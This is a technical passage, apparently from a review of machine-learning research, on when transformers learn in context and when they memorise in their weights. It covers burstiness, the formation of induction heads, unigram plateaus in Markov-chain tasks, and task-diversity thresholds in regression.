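Coexistence also looks less complete when the scoring counts all labels. The networks trained with α = 1 then had relatively low in-context scores, though still above chance, because they less often gave either label from the context. When the scoring considered only those two labels, they usually chose the correct one. These networks have both abilities but don't reliably apply the right one. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran the task in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*. They describe the conditions for coexistence as restrictive and found that neither ability reached its best level.

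### Recurrent networks

Chan and colleagues then replaced the transformer with two kinds of recurrent network, a simple one and an LSTM. They tried each with 2 or 12 layers and 15 combinations of learning-rate settings. None scored above chance on the in-context probe, although the training data had 1,600 classes and 90 per cent bursty sequences. The transformers were at least as good at in-weights learning, so a stronger tendency to memorise doesn't explain why the recurrent networks failed.

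A larger search showed that recurrent networks can learn this task in context, though they seldom do. In *Is attention required for ICL?*, Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023) repeated the burstiness experiment with 13 network designs in 1,512 training runs. The three recurrent designs still failed on average, but in their best runs all three learned in context when 90 or 100 per cent of the sequences were bursty, and one of them, the GRU, did so at 50 per cent. Lee and colleagues attribute these successes to lucky combinations of settings.

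Designs differed widely even among those that use attention. The design of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, produced in-context learning when half the sequences were bursty. The design of OpenAI's older GPT-2 is similar, but it needed 90 per cent of sequences to be bursty. Lee and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how each design encodes positions. None of the 13 designs learned to use the context when no sequences were bursty. All the runs reached nearly perfect training accuracy, so the training results could not be used to tell which networks had learned to use the context.

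### The same effects with random vectors

Reddy tested the same data properties with random vectors in place of drawings and only two attention layers. An item of class k is

x = (μₖ + εη) / √(1 + ε²),

where μₖ is a fixed random vector for the class, η is a new random vector for each item, and ε sets the amount of variation within the class. Burstiness has its own number, B, which is how many of the N items come from the query's class. With B = 1, the context always contains exactly one match.

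The results agreed with those on Omniglot. Raising K, B or ε increased in-context accuracy and lowered in-weights accuracy. Both kinds of learning appeared at a Zipf exponent of 1, and again the network memorised only the common classes.

The simpler set-up rules out some alternative explanations. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, more classes also meant more labels. Reddy kept the number of labels (L) at 32 as the number of classes (K) increased, so the effect of K can't come from the number of labels. Reddy also used random vectors instead of images, so symmetry can't make two classes look the same, and there is no image encoder that might learn to recognise characters better in one condition than another. Two attention layers were enough, which makes it possible to study the circuit responsible.

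The effect of K has appeared in other small systems too. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) reports that with two classes a transformer immediately learned to answer from its weights, whereas with 512 or 2,048 it relied on the context for longer. *An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning* (2026) adapts Reddy's task to a transformer made of transistors, and reports that 10 classes encouraged memorising while 100 encouraged in-context learning. The number of classes at which training starts to favour in-context learning over memorising thus differs between set-ups.

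Reddy also showed that the network has enough capacity to learn both abilities, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the trade-off. When the classes in the context were random draws, with no guaranteed match, the same network learned to answer perfectly from its weights. When some training sequences had no guaranteed match and others contained only new classes with random labels, the network acquired both abilities, which it needed to reach zero loss. In the ordinary task, either ability alone brings the loss close to zero, leaving little pressure to learn the other.

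Reddy's network always ended up answering from its weights if even some of the training sequences were non-bursty, which conflicts with the Omniglot experiments, where Chan and colleagues obtained strong in-context learning with 10 per cent non-bursty sequences. Reddy's result is expected, because a perfect memoriser gets every sequence right and so has a lower loss than a pure induction head, which gets almost all the non-bursty sequences wrong. Chan and colleagues had more classes to memorise and stopped after 500,000 steps, so their networks may not have reached the solution with the lowest loss. In-context accuracy in this task therefore depends on when training stops as well as on the data.

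### What the comparisons can show about cause

In each comparison, the experimenters changed a setting of the data and kept the network and training procedure the same. The change in the data therefore caused the change in strategy, at least for that network and amount of training. It is harder to say which aspect of the change was responsible. More classes, rarer classes and noisier items all make labels harder to store, and that difficulty might explain several effects that seem separate.

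Bryan Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined this possibility with a small task in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*. Five common classes supplied 90 per cent of the queries, and five rare ones supplied the rest. The context was a single item–label pair, which came from the query's class in 90 per cent of sequences. To measure how hard each strategy was, they trained one reference network only on sequences without a relevant context, so that it had to memorise, and another only on sequences with one. They compared both with an ordinary network, using training sets of 64 to about a million sequences.

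As the training set grew, the memorising reference network improved, and the ordinary network stopped using the context. It stopped sooner for common classes than for rare ones, so for a time it answered common queries from its weights and rare ones from the context. When the researchers doubled the noise in the items, memorising stayed unreliable, and the ordinary network kept using the context even with the largest training sets. They concluded that the network's use of the context depends on how learnable the data are, which the distribution affects only indirectly.

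Bryan Chan and colleagues tested in-context learning with one relevant pair in the context. That pair's label is always the right answer, so a network that simply copied it would score as well as an induction head. They also ran a version with four pairs, and there the network failed to learn in context when too few of the four were relevant. With 95 rare classes instead of 5, in-context learning was harder to start but lasted to larger training sets.

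Chen and colleagues found more direct evidence for the role of difficulty by changing the image encoder but not the data, so burstiness and the number of classes stayed the same. They increased the encoder's output from 64 to 512 numbers, then compressed it back to 64 before it reached the transformer. In-context learning almost disappeared, and in-weights learning improved greatly. They suggest that the network doesn't use the context when the vector for a single image is informative enough to give the answer. If so, a better encoder can cancel the effect of a data property such as burstiness.

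Chen and colleagues also compared the vectors inside the trained networks. The query's vector depended mainly on which character it was in networks good at in-weights learning, but changed with the label the context gave that character in networks good at in-context learning. They propose that the two kinds of information interfere because a transformer encodes them in the same space. They also built a network with separate pathways for the context and the query, which had both abilities across a range of training conditions where ordinary transformers had mostly one or the other. Reddy's mixed training shows that an ordinary transformer can also have both abilities, so a shared space doesn't make the conflict inevitable.

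The way a network acquires its depth also affects its in-context and in-weights accuracy. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained several networks on the same bursty, fixed-label Omniglot sequences. One was an ordinary 12-layer transformer. Another started with 4 layers and grew to 12 during training by duplicating some of them, and a third applied the same 4 layers three times. The grown and looped networks kept more in-context accuracy and had lower in-weights accuracy than the ordinary one.

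The effect of depth itself is unsettled. In Kapl and colleagues' experiment, an ordinary 4-layer network performed much like the grown one on both probes, so it kept more in-context learning than the ordinary 12-layer network. Chen and colleagues found instead that 12 layers gave stronger in-context learning and weaker in-weights learning than 4.

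## Token-sequence experiments: simple statistics learned before copying

In an item–label experiment, the network predicts only the last label of each sequence, but a language model has to predict every next token. Simple counts can help with this. In the sequence A B A B A A B A, unigram statistics, the frequencies of single tokens, favour A as the next token, because five of the eight tokens are A. Bigram statistics favour B, because B has followed A three times out of four. A model that gives A a probability near 5/8 is probably using unigrams, and one that gives B a probability near 3/4 is probably using bigrams. A model could also use stored bigrams, meaning how often B followed A across the training data, instead of counts from the sequence.

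Transformers trained on such sequences learn the simple statistics first and the induction head later. It is less clear whether the early solution speeds up or slows the learning of the later one.

### Stored bigrams and bigrams from the context

Bietti and colleagues generated sequences that require both kinds of bigram to predict. They measured how often each of 65 characters follows each of the others in a sample of Shakespeare, then produced sequences of N = 256 characters with the same frequencies, except after a few "trigger" characters. Each trigger had a single successor throughout a sequence, drawn at random for each new sequence. If "a" is a trigger, "b" might follow every "a" in one sequence and "k" every "a" in the next. To predict the successor with certainty from the trigger's second appearance onwards, a network must look back at what followed the trigger earlier in the sequence.

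A two-layer transformer got more than 99 per cent of these predictions right when the triggers were the same characters throughout training, and 95 per cent when they varied. A one-layer transformer got about 55 per cent right. The two-layer network had formed an induction head, but with fixed triggers the head responded only to those characters. The network's weights stored which characters to look up, so even this in-context mechanism relied partly on memory.

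When the triggers varied, the head responded to every repeated character, most of which were not triggers, so the network had to choose between the copied character and the stored statistics. Bietti and colleagues found that it often used the copied character when that character was an unlikely successor in ordinary text. This makes sense because an "x" after a "q" suggests that "q" is a trigger, while a "u" would be expected there anyway.

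The network learned the stored bigrams quickly and the induction head more slowly. To see why, Bietti and colleagues simplified the transformer so that each trainable matrix had one function. They froze the embeddings and several matrices, and worked out what the remaining four matrices would have to store as associative memories. In the table, x(a) is the input embedding of token a, o(a) is the vector the output stage uses to score a, and p(t) marks position t. The vectors x₁(a) and x₂(a) are copies of x(a) that the first and second attention heads move to other positions.

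| Matrix | What it has to store | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer attention | Σ p(t) p(t−1)ᵀ, over positions t | Each position attends to the one before it |
| Second-layer attention | Σ x(a) x₁(a)ᵀ, over triggers a | The current token attends to positions that an earlier copy of it preceded |
| Second-layer output | Σ o(a) x₂(a)ᵀ, over all tokens a | The token found there gets a higher score |
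| Feed-forward layer | Σ log P(b given a) o(b) x(a)ᵀ, over all pairs a, b | Each token b gets the score log P(b given a) |

The last row shows how a matrix can hold a table of frequencies. Multiplying the matrix by x(a) leaves only the terms for a, so each b gets the score log P(b given a), which the output stage turns back into a probability.

The scores from the feed-forward layer and the induction head add up. As *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* points out, the logarithm of a probability is never positive, so stored knowledge in this construction can only lower a token's score. If b follows a once in a thousand times, b's score drops by 6.9, and the induction head has to outweigh that. Simple addition would therefore make the network least likely to copy unlikely successors, but the network that Bietti and colleagues trained often did copy them. They suggest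 that the feed-forward layer learns to take the head's output into account, in which case the table describes the layer only approximately.

### The induction head forms from the output backwards

To find the order in which the parts of the induction head develop, Bietti and colleagues trained the network on the trigger predictions alone and froze different matrices for the first 300 steps. The two attention matrices learned nothing useful until the output matrix had learned its associations. The output matrix could learn these by itself, while attention was still spread evenly over the sequence.

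It can learn this early because, when attention is even, the second layer passes on an average of all the tokens in the context. A trigger's successor is certain to be in that average from the trigger's second appearance onwards, whereas any other token may be absent. Gradient descent therefore raises the scores of tokens that are present in the context. The resulting predictions are poor, since many tokens are present, but attending to the right position now improves them, so the second attention layer begins to match tokens. Once it does, attending to the previous position in the first layer also improves the predictions. In a simplified setting, Bietti and colleagues proved that three gradient steps, one for each matrix in this order, are enough to produce the induction head.

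In-context learning developed more slowly when there were fewer triggers, when triggers were rare, and when they changed between sequences. A network trained on successors that were common in ordinary text was less accurate when tested on unusual ones, while a network trained on successors drawn evenly from all characters did well on both.

### Feed-forward layers and the common continuation

In this task, stored bigrams and context-specific ones apply to different tokens. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, made them compete for the same prediction. They used one trigger, again with a new successor for each sequence, but half the time a fixed "noise" token followed the trigger instead. The noise token represents a word like "the", which can plausibly follow "John gave a book to" regardless of who else the text has mentioned.

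The network learned within a few steps to predict the noise token after the trigger. It learned to find the successor in the context only later, and by the end it gave the noise token a probability of about one half, matching the training data. When Chen, Bruna and Bietti then removed the second layer's feed-forward part, the probability of the correct successor rose to about 0.98. The feed-forward layer had stored the noise, and the second attention layer had learned to attend to earlier places where the successor followed the trigger and skip those where the noise token did.

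Chen, Bruna and Bietti explain the order by how noisy the first gradient step is. The trigger is always the last token, and the noise token is the answer in half of all sequences, so the feed-forward layer repeatedly receives the same pairing. The attention layer receives an average of the whole context, which dilutes the pairing. In a one-layer version of the model with V ordinary tokens, one step raises the noise token's score above all the others. At equal learning rates, attention contributes about 1/V as much to this margin as the feed-forward layer does. The number of sequences needed to learn the association therefore hardly depends on V for the feed-forward layer, but is proportional to V for attention.

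This separation requires a feed-forward layer. In a network without one, Chen, Bruna and Bietti found both kinds of information in different directions of the attention layer's value matrix. They removed much of the noise by discarding the matrix's weakest components.

They looked for the same pattern in Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training. Given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", the one-billion-parameter model predicted "the" from about step 10 to step 1,000. It began to favour the correct name after about step 2,000. At step 14,000, the name was 2.3 times as likely as "the", and simplifying the feed-forward weights raised this to 12.3 times.

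A second test fits the division less neatly. The same treatment raised the probability of "Spain" after "Madrid is located in" from 0.08 to 0.30, although "Spain" isn't in the prompt and must come from the weights. Chen, Bruna and Bietti count this as reasoning because the answer depends on more than the last word. The treatment thus removed the common continuation of a single word, while other stored knowledge remained. On school mathematics problems, it raised the accuracy of the model Phi-3 from 56.0 to 66.1 per cent with one worked example in the prompt, but lowered it slightly, from 82.7 to 82.3 per cent, with eight.

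### From unigrams to bigrams in Markov chains

In these tasks the early solution is stored in the weights. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) removed that option in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* by drawing a new Markov chain for every sequence. Knowing one chain's transition probabilities doesn't help predict another's, so a network can beat a uniform guess only by using the context. As *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) notes, this set-up assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out the choice between recognising a familiar chain and estimating a new one.

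Most of the chains had two or three states, and the sequences were 100 tokens long. Every set of transition probabilities was equally likely. If token a has appeared nₐ times with a successor, and b was that successor nₐᵦ times, the best bigram estimate with V possible tokens is

P(b given a) = (nₐᵦ + 1) / (nₐ + V).

For A B A B A A B A, this gives B a probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 2/3. The estimate is a little closer to 1/2 than the raw frequency of 3/4 because it comes from only four observations.

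Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers without feed-forward layers and compared their predictions throughout training with uniform, unigram and bigram predictions. The models' predictions were uniform at first and soon came close to the unigram predictions. The loss then stayed almost flat for a long time before dropping abruptly to near the bigram level. After the drop, the attention in both layers matched that of a statistical induction head, which estimates bigram frequencies by averaging over the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

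The stages came in the same order in ten runs with different random seeds, although the drop came at different times. One-layer transformers never got beyond unigrams, even with eight times as much training. When the next token depended on the previous two, a larger network with three attention heads per layer moved in stages from uniform guesses to unigrams, then bigrams, then trigrams.

The unigram stage is already in-context learning, because the network takes its token counts from the current sequence. A loss that falls as the context grows is therefore not enough to show that a network has an induction head.

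### Evidence that unigrams delay the induction head

Edelman and colleagues suspected that the unigram solution was slowing the network's learning. To test this, they trained networks on different distributions of two-state chains and evaluated all of them on the original distribution. At one extreme, the next state hardly depended on the current one, so unigram counts were the best predictor. At the other, both states were about equally common in the long run, as in a chain that has a 90 per cent chance of staying in its current state at each step. Unigram frequencies in such a chain approach one half and don't help predict the next state, while bigram counts predict it well. Networks trained close to this second extreme learned to use bigrams much faster, without a long plateau.

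A simplified model suggests how the delay might arise. If the current token is a, the model gives each candidate b the score

score(b) = Σₜ [token t is b] · Σ_d h(d) · M(a, token t−d).

The weight h(d) sets how much the model uses the token d places before position t, and M sets how strongly it matches one token with another. To count bigrams, the model needs h to put all its weight on d = 1, the previous token, and an M that matches each token only with itself. To count unigrams, it needs h to put all its weight on d = 0 and an M that treats all tokens alike.

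Edelman and colleagues calculated the first gradient step from a uniform start. M moves in the right direction, because the entries that match a token with itself grow about four times as much as the others. But h grows most at d = 0, which is the unigram setting. It grows fastest at d = 1 only in the second step, once M has begun to match tokens with themselves. When both states are equally common, the strong early growth at d = 0 disappears.

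The calculation also predicted a side effect that appeared in real transformers shortly before the loss dropped. Attention grew at a distance of one token and also at three, five and other odd distances, although these longer distances are no use in the final solution. In an equal-frequency chain whose neighbouring states have correlation λ, states d places apart have correlation λᵈ. The gradient at distance d depends on the average of λ · λᵈ = λᵈ⁺¹ over many chains. When d is odd, this is an even power, so chains that tend to stay and chains that tend to switch contribute with the same sign, whereas their contributions cancel when d is even.

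This supports the model's account of how the first layer learns, but it doesn't establish that unigrams cause the plateau. The simplified model spent little or no time at the unigram stage, even though it can represent that solution. The change of training data also strengthened the bigram signal as well as removing competition from unigrams. The square of the correlation λ averages 1/6 in the original distribution and 1/3 in chains with exactly equal frequencies, so some of the faster learning could come from the stronger signal. Edelman and colleagues write only that the unigram solution "may delay" the final one.

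### Evidence that guessing among labels helps

Reddy's item–label experiments suggest the opposite. The networks slowly learned to guess one of the labels in the context, which raises accuracy from 1/L to 1/N, and then abruptly learned to match items. Reddy wanted to know whether the guessing was necessary for the matching or simply came before it.

During the slow phase, the networks increasingly chose their answers from the context labels, and the query attended more to label positions. Reddy tested these changes separately in a reduced model of the induction head. The abrupt transition still happened when the query could not attend more to label positions than to item positions, so it did not require that attention pattern. Reddy then removed the benefit of guessing among the context labels by setting L = N = 8, so that each context contained every label exactly once. Only two of six runs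 learned to match items, while the other four slowly settled on a worse solution. The full two-layer network was also unreliable when L = N, but it was reliable when there were more labels than items.

Reddy explains this with three quantities, one for each stage of the computation. Write s for how strongly each token attends to the previous one in the first layer, m for how strongly the second layer attends to a match, and c for how well the classifier turns a label's vector into the corresponding answer. With one matching item in the context, the loss is approximately

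loss = log(1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (L − N)e^(−z′)), where

z = c(eʸ − 1)/(eʸ + 2N), z′ = c·eʸ/(eʸ + 2N) and y = m·eˢ/(eˢ + N).

The N − 1 term covers the wrong labels in the context, and the L − N term covers the labels absent from it. All three quantities start at zero, where the loss is log L. In the guessing phase, only c increases, which leaves z at zero but raises z′. This rules out the absent labels and moves the loss towards log N. With 32 labels and 8 items, the loss falls from 3.47 towards 2.08.

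Guessing matters because the benefit of a small increase in m is proportional to c, and the benefit of a small increase in s is proportional to c times m. Neither attention layer can help reduce the loss until the classifier can read labels. Once c has grown, m starts to grow, followed by s. Each increase raises the benefit of increasing the others, so the loss falls suddenly. The order is the same as in Bietti and colleagues' network, where the output matrix was learned first and the first attention layer last.

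When L = N, there are no absent labels to rule out, so increasing c alone does not lower the loss. The starting point is then a saddle, a flat spot from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Near it, z is roughly c·m/((N + 1)(2N + 1)), so the loss falls if c and m are both positive or both negative. Positive values lead to the induction head. With negative values, the model attends to everything except the match and lowers the scores of the labels it finds there, which is a weak form of elimination. Small differences at the start determine which of these a run learns.

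### Balanced labels and other small biases

In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) found a much smaller intermediate step. Their task has only two labels and N = 100 items, and each token contains both an item and its label, so one attention layer is enough. The query is a copy of one of the items in the context. Both labels almost always appear in the context, so picking one of them at random is no better than chance.

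Counting labels still gives a slight advantage. The items' labels are random, so a typical context might have 55 of one label and 45 of the other, and always choosing the majority label is right about 54 per cent of the time. To remove this advantage, Nguyen and Reddy trained networks on contexts with exactly 50 of each label, with at least 20 runs for each number of items K in the training set. Far fewer runs learned to use the context, and those that did needed a much larger K. Some runs got stuck at intermediate solutions.

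The mathematics is almost the same as in Reddy's case. In a reduced model, let c be the weight given to labels from the context and m the strength of matching. While both are small, attention to the context lowers the loss by an amount roughly proportional to c·eᵐ when the labels are random, and to c(eᵐ − 1) when they are balanced. When m is zero and the labels are random, increasing c still lowers the loss, and once c has grown, increasing m lowers it further. When m is zero and the labels are balanced, the reduction is zero for any c, so training again starts at a saddle. The model can again go wrong by learning elimination. In a balanced context, the 99 items other than the match have 50 labels of the wrong kind and 49 of the right kind, so voting against them gives a very faint signal.

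Gibson and colleagues looked for similar effects in how a network leaves the unigram plateau in the Markov-chain task. They reduced a two-layer transformer to a few parameters and trained it on new chains with ten states. The parameters that mattered were again s, the strength of previous-token attention, and m, the strength of matching. The networks always learned the induction head, even though a simple calculation with averages suggests that the loss depends only on the product of s and m, which would make the plateau a saddle and leave the outcome to chance. A more careful calculation revealed two small biases that favour the induction head.

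One of them increases s. Averaged over random chains, the next state is the same as the state before the current one with a probability of about 10.8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent by chance. The excess comes from states that tend to repeat themselves. A network can exploit this by attending to the previous token and predicting it again. The finished induction head does not use this prediction, but it relies on the same attention to the previous token.

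The other bias increases m. On the plateau, the first layer gives each position an average of all the tokens so far. Suppose B often follows A. At a position that holds B, the average contains slightly more A than usual, because an A probably came just before. If the second layer attends more to positions whose averages contain more A, it will therefore attend slightly more to B, which is a good prediction after A. The effect is about 1/i at position i, so its sum over the sequence grows with log N. As a result, m is the faster of the two to develop, and the second layer again develops ahead of the first.

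To test the theory, Gibson and colleagues replaced only the second-to-last state of each sequence with a random draw, which removes the bias towards s. As predicted, m still grew in proportion to training time t, while s grew as t² instead of t, because its growth now depended on m. The theory also predicts that the plateau lasts for a time proportional to N/log N when the network is trained only on the last prediction of each sequence, and experiments with plain gradient descent matched this. More sophisticated optimisers and position encodings have effects that the theory leaves out.

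The length of the plateau depends heavily on the task. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) trained networks to recall one of several pairs in the context, and found that the plateau's length grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the number of pairs made the plateau almost five times as long.

### How a partial solution can both help and delay

The results disagree partly because the experiments measured different things. Edelman and colleagues measured how quickly networks reached the full solution, whereas the experiments with L = N and with balanced labels mainly counted how many runs reached it. An early solution could delay the full solution in a typical run and still make runs more likely to reach it.

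The experiments also differ in what could still guide learning after the researchers removed the partial solution. In Markov chains with equally common states, neighbouring tokens are still strongly related, so the gradient still points towards matching, and the partial solution no longer interferes. With L = N or with balanced labels, nothing else makes the first small change reduce the loss, so the network starts on a saddle.

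The most useful way to distinguish partial solutions is probably by which components they train. Guessing among context labels trains the classifier to read labels, which an induction head also needs. Counting unigrams requires attention to the tokens themselves, whereas an induction head requires information about the tokens before them. Edelman and colleagues calculate that learning to count unigrams therefore pushes the first layer towards the wrong setting. The unigram plateau can still help prepare another layer, because Gibson and colleagues' biases also operate then, including the one that strengthens matching while the first layer is still averaging.

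If this is right, a stepping stone should matter less when the component it trains is in place from the start. Reddy mentions weight tying as a possible case. Many language models use this technique, in which the same vectors are used to read tokens in and to score them as outputs. It would align the classifier with the labels before training begins, and might make the guessing phase unnecessary. For unigrams, a cleaner test would make the two states equally common without strengthening the correlation between neighbours. Any change in speed could then be attributed to the absence of the unigram solution.

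## Experiments with known best predictors: how many tasks make a model generalise

Edelman and colleagues drew a new Markov chain for every sequence, so their networks had no fixed chains to memorise. When every training sequence instead comes from one of K fixed chains or functions, a network can either recognise which one it is seeing or estimate it from the sequence alone. For a few kinds of task, exact formulas give the best possible predictions for each approach. Experimenters can then compare a network's predictions with both formulas on any sequence and at any stage of training, which tells them more than an accuracy score does.

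### The two predictors for linear regression

Raventós and colleagues reused Garg and colleagues' regression task, in which y = w·x, but added random noise of variance σ² to each y and used only K weight vectors w, or tasks, in training. Under squared error, the best prediction of y for a new x is the average of the possible answers, weighted by their probability given the examples. This average depends on which tasks are considered possible.

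The memorising predictor allows only the K training tasks, w₁ to w_K, and treats them as equally likely beforehand. Its estimate is

ŵ = Σₖ pₖwₖ, where pₖ is proportional to exp(−Σᵢ(yᵢ − wₖ·xᵢ)² / 2σ²) and the pₖ sum to 1.

The generalising predictor instead uses the distribution that supplied these tasks, in which each component of w follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average then works out as ridge regression:

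ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Each row of X holds the x of one example, y lists the answers, and I is the identity matrix. Without the term σ²I, this would be ordinary least squares. The extra term pulls the estimate towards zero, most strongly when the examples are few or noisy. Both predictors then output ŵ·x.

Suppose the training tasks are the slopes −1 and +1, the noise variance σ² is 0.25, and the context holds two examples, both with x = 1 and y = 0.4. The slope +1 misses each answer by 0.6, so its squared errors add up to 0.72 and its weight is proportional to exp(−0.72/0.5), or 0.237. The slope −1 misses each answer by 1.4, which gives exp(−3.92/0.5), or 0.0004. The first weight is about 600 times the second, so the memorising predictor estimates a slope of about 0.997. Ridge regression divides the sum of xy by σ² plus the sum of x², which gives 0.8/2.25, or about 0.356.

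If −1 and +1 are the only slopes that occur, two readings of 0.4 are almost certainly noisy readings of +1, and 0.997 is the better estimate. If the true slope is 0.4, the memorising predictor is badly wrong, and more data move its estimate even closer to +1. Each further example with x = 1 and y = 0.4 multiplies the odds in favour of +1 by about 25, while the ridge regression estimate approaches 0.4.

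Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, extend the two definitions to other mixtures of tasks. They measure where a network falls between the two predictors with a relative distance, which is 0 if its outputs match the generalising predictor and 1 if they match the memorising one. A network that estimated a slope of 0.5 in the example would score 0.23. They trained transformers on regression, on an item–label task and on predicting draws from an urn. In all three, the score divided the experiments into a memorising region and a generalising region, and networks trained on more tasks tended to generalise.

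Relative distance alone can mislead. A network that estimated a slope of −5 would be far from both predictors, but it would score 0, the same as a network doing ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore also report the absolute distances.

### The task-diversity threshold in regression

Raventós and colleagues used weight vectors of eight numbers each. Every training sequence had N = 16 examples, with new inputs and new noise of variance 0.25. The main network was an eight-layer transformer trained for 500,000 steps with 256 sequences per step, or 128 million sequences in all.

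With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the memorising predictor. Its error was close to the minimum on the training tasks and well above that of ridge regression on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, and it did much better than the memorising predictor on new tasks. The memorising predictor also approaches ridge regression as the number of training tasks grows, because the gaps between them shrink, but far more slowly than the network did.

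This change is gradual, so it doesn't define a threshold. To find one, Raventós and colleagues kept the number of tasks, K, fixed and gave the network more sequences per task, which one would expect to favour memorising. When K was between about 1,000 and 2¹⁴ (16,384), the extra data moved the network away from ridge regression. From 2¹⁵ tasks (32,768), it moved the network closer to ridge regression, even on the training tasks. They place the task-diversity threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks. At 2¹⁵ tasks, the network had seen about 3,900 sequences from each task in the standard run.

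A smaller, four-layer network had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training it four times as long did not change the threshold. With up to 1,024 tasks, the network first approached ridge regression and later moved away, at a time that grew roughly as the square root of K. With more than 1,024 tasks, it was still approaching ridge regression after two million steps. Raventós and colleagues argue from this break in the pattern that the threshold is not just a result of too little training, although no finite run can rule out a later return to memorising.

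The researchers also tested whether the network was still memorising, but too imprecisely to tell neighbouring tasks apart. They compared it with a blurred memorising predictor, which replaces each training task with a cloud of similar tasks. The network did better, even when the width of the clouds was chosen to give the best results on new tasks. In another experiment, they drew tasks from a Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme values than a normal distribution. Networks above the threshold matched the best predictor for these tasks, which is no longer ridge regression. This makes it unlikely that transformers simply default to ridge regression.

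The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, from about 2¹⁴ tasks in 8 dimensions to 2¹⁶ in 32. This growth is modest compared with that of the number of tasks needed to cover the space, which is exponential in the dimension. Weight decay lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse. Extra layers or wider embeddings raised the threshold in the small network, but wider embeddings didn't change it in the main network.

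### Why generalising is a puzzle

For any finite K, the memorising predictor has a lower expected loss on the training tasks than ridge regression. In the example with slopes −1 and +1, after two examples at x = 1, the mean squared error of the estimated slope is about 0.007 for the memorising predictor and 0.111 for ridge regression. The difference shrinks as K grows. Above the threshold, further training made the network more like ridge regression, even though the memorising predictor has a lower training loss.

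Limited capacity is an obvious but incomplete explanation. Wurgaft and colleagues ask why a network that cannot memorise learns the solution that matches the process that generated the tasks, rather than another imperfect solution. They also ask why some networks learn this solution first and then lose it. Raventós and colleagues suspect that something in the training procedure acts as implicit regularisation.

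Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, call this kind of generalisation "rather paradoxical" and propose, based on a simpler kind of model, that it is an unfinished form of memorising. Their experiments with transformers also suggest that K alone doesn't determine whether a network generalises or memorises. They trained networks on different sets of 256 tasks, all with the same mean and covariance. In one set, they also matched the fourth-order statistics, which reflect how common extreme values are, to those of a normal distribution. The network trained on that set generalised throughout training, while one trained on an ordinary random set generalised for a time and then memorised.

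### Four phases in Markov chains

In regression, a network can either memorise or generalise. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, added a second distinction, between using unigram and bigram statistics. They drew a fixed set of between 4 and 2,048 ten-state Markov chains and trained a two-layer transformer on 512-token sequences from them.

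The two choices give four predictors. A memorising predictor averages the stored chains' transition probabilities from the current state, weighting each chain by how well it fits the context. The fit is based on how often either each state or each transition occurs in the context. A generalising predictor uses the context's unigram or bigram frequencies directly, without the stored chains.

Suppose there are two training chains with the states A and B. One stays in its current state with probability 0.9, and the other with probability 0.1. After the context A A A B B, the four predictors give the following probabilities that the next state is B:

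| | Unigram statistics | Bigram statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Generalising | 0.40 | 0.67 |

A and B are equally common in both chains over the long run, so the unigram memoriser cannot distinguish the chains and averages 0.9 and 0.1. The bigram memoriser counts three transitions that stay and one that switches, which makes the first chain 81 times as likely as the second. The unigram generaliser uses the proportion of tokens that are B, which is two out of five. The bigram generaliser uses the one transition from B, which led to B, and calculates (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) with the smoothed estimate that Edelman and colleagues also used.

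Park and colleagues used two tests to tell which predictor a network resembled. In one, they shuffled the context, which preserves the unigram counts but destroys the information in the transitions. If the predictions become much worse, the network was using bigrams. In the other, they gave the network a sequence from a new chain, worked out the transition probabilities implied by its predictions, and checked whether these were closer to some training chain than to any chain in a fresh random set of the same size. If the network has not stored the training chains, the probabilities should be no more likely to lie closest to a training chain than to a random one.

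Together, the tests divided the combinations of K and training time into four regions, or phases, one for each predictor. Networks trained on few chains ended up memorising, and those trained on many ended up generalising. Networks trained on an intermediate number changed from memorising to generalising and then slowly back to memorising. After 839 training steps, the error on new chains fell slowly as K rose to 64 and then dropped abruptly. Above 64, networks predicted new chains almost as well as familiar ones.

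The phases blend into each other near their boundaries. Park and colleagues also fitted each network's outputs as a weighted average of the four predictors, and the fit was nearly perfect in all settings. Near a boundary, two predictors could both have substantial weight. The researchers estimated the weights only from familiar chains, but the weights still predicted how performance on new chains would rise and fall during training.

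The phase boundaries also depended on the design of the experiment. Making the embeddings four times as wide raised the number of chains needed for bigram generalising sixteenfold, to 1,024. The small regression network's threshold had also risen with its capacity, but Kirsch and colleagues had found that width helps networks learn new tasks. With only two states per chain, which makes the transition probabilities easy to store, networks almost never reached bigram generalising, even with 2,048 chains.

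Gibson and colleagues reproduced the four phases with a different measurement. They computed the divergence between the network's predictions and those of each of the four predictors, giving familiar and new chains equal weight in the average. At almost every K, the network's outputs were at first closest to the unigram generaliser. The network then went directly to bigram generalising when there were many chains, but moved through unigram memorising to bigram memorising when there were few. The training loss also levelled off near the losses of particular predictors.

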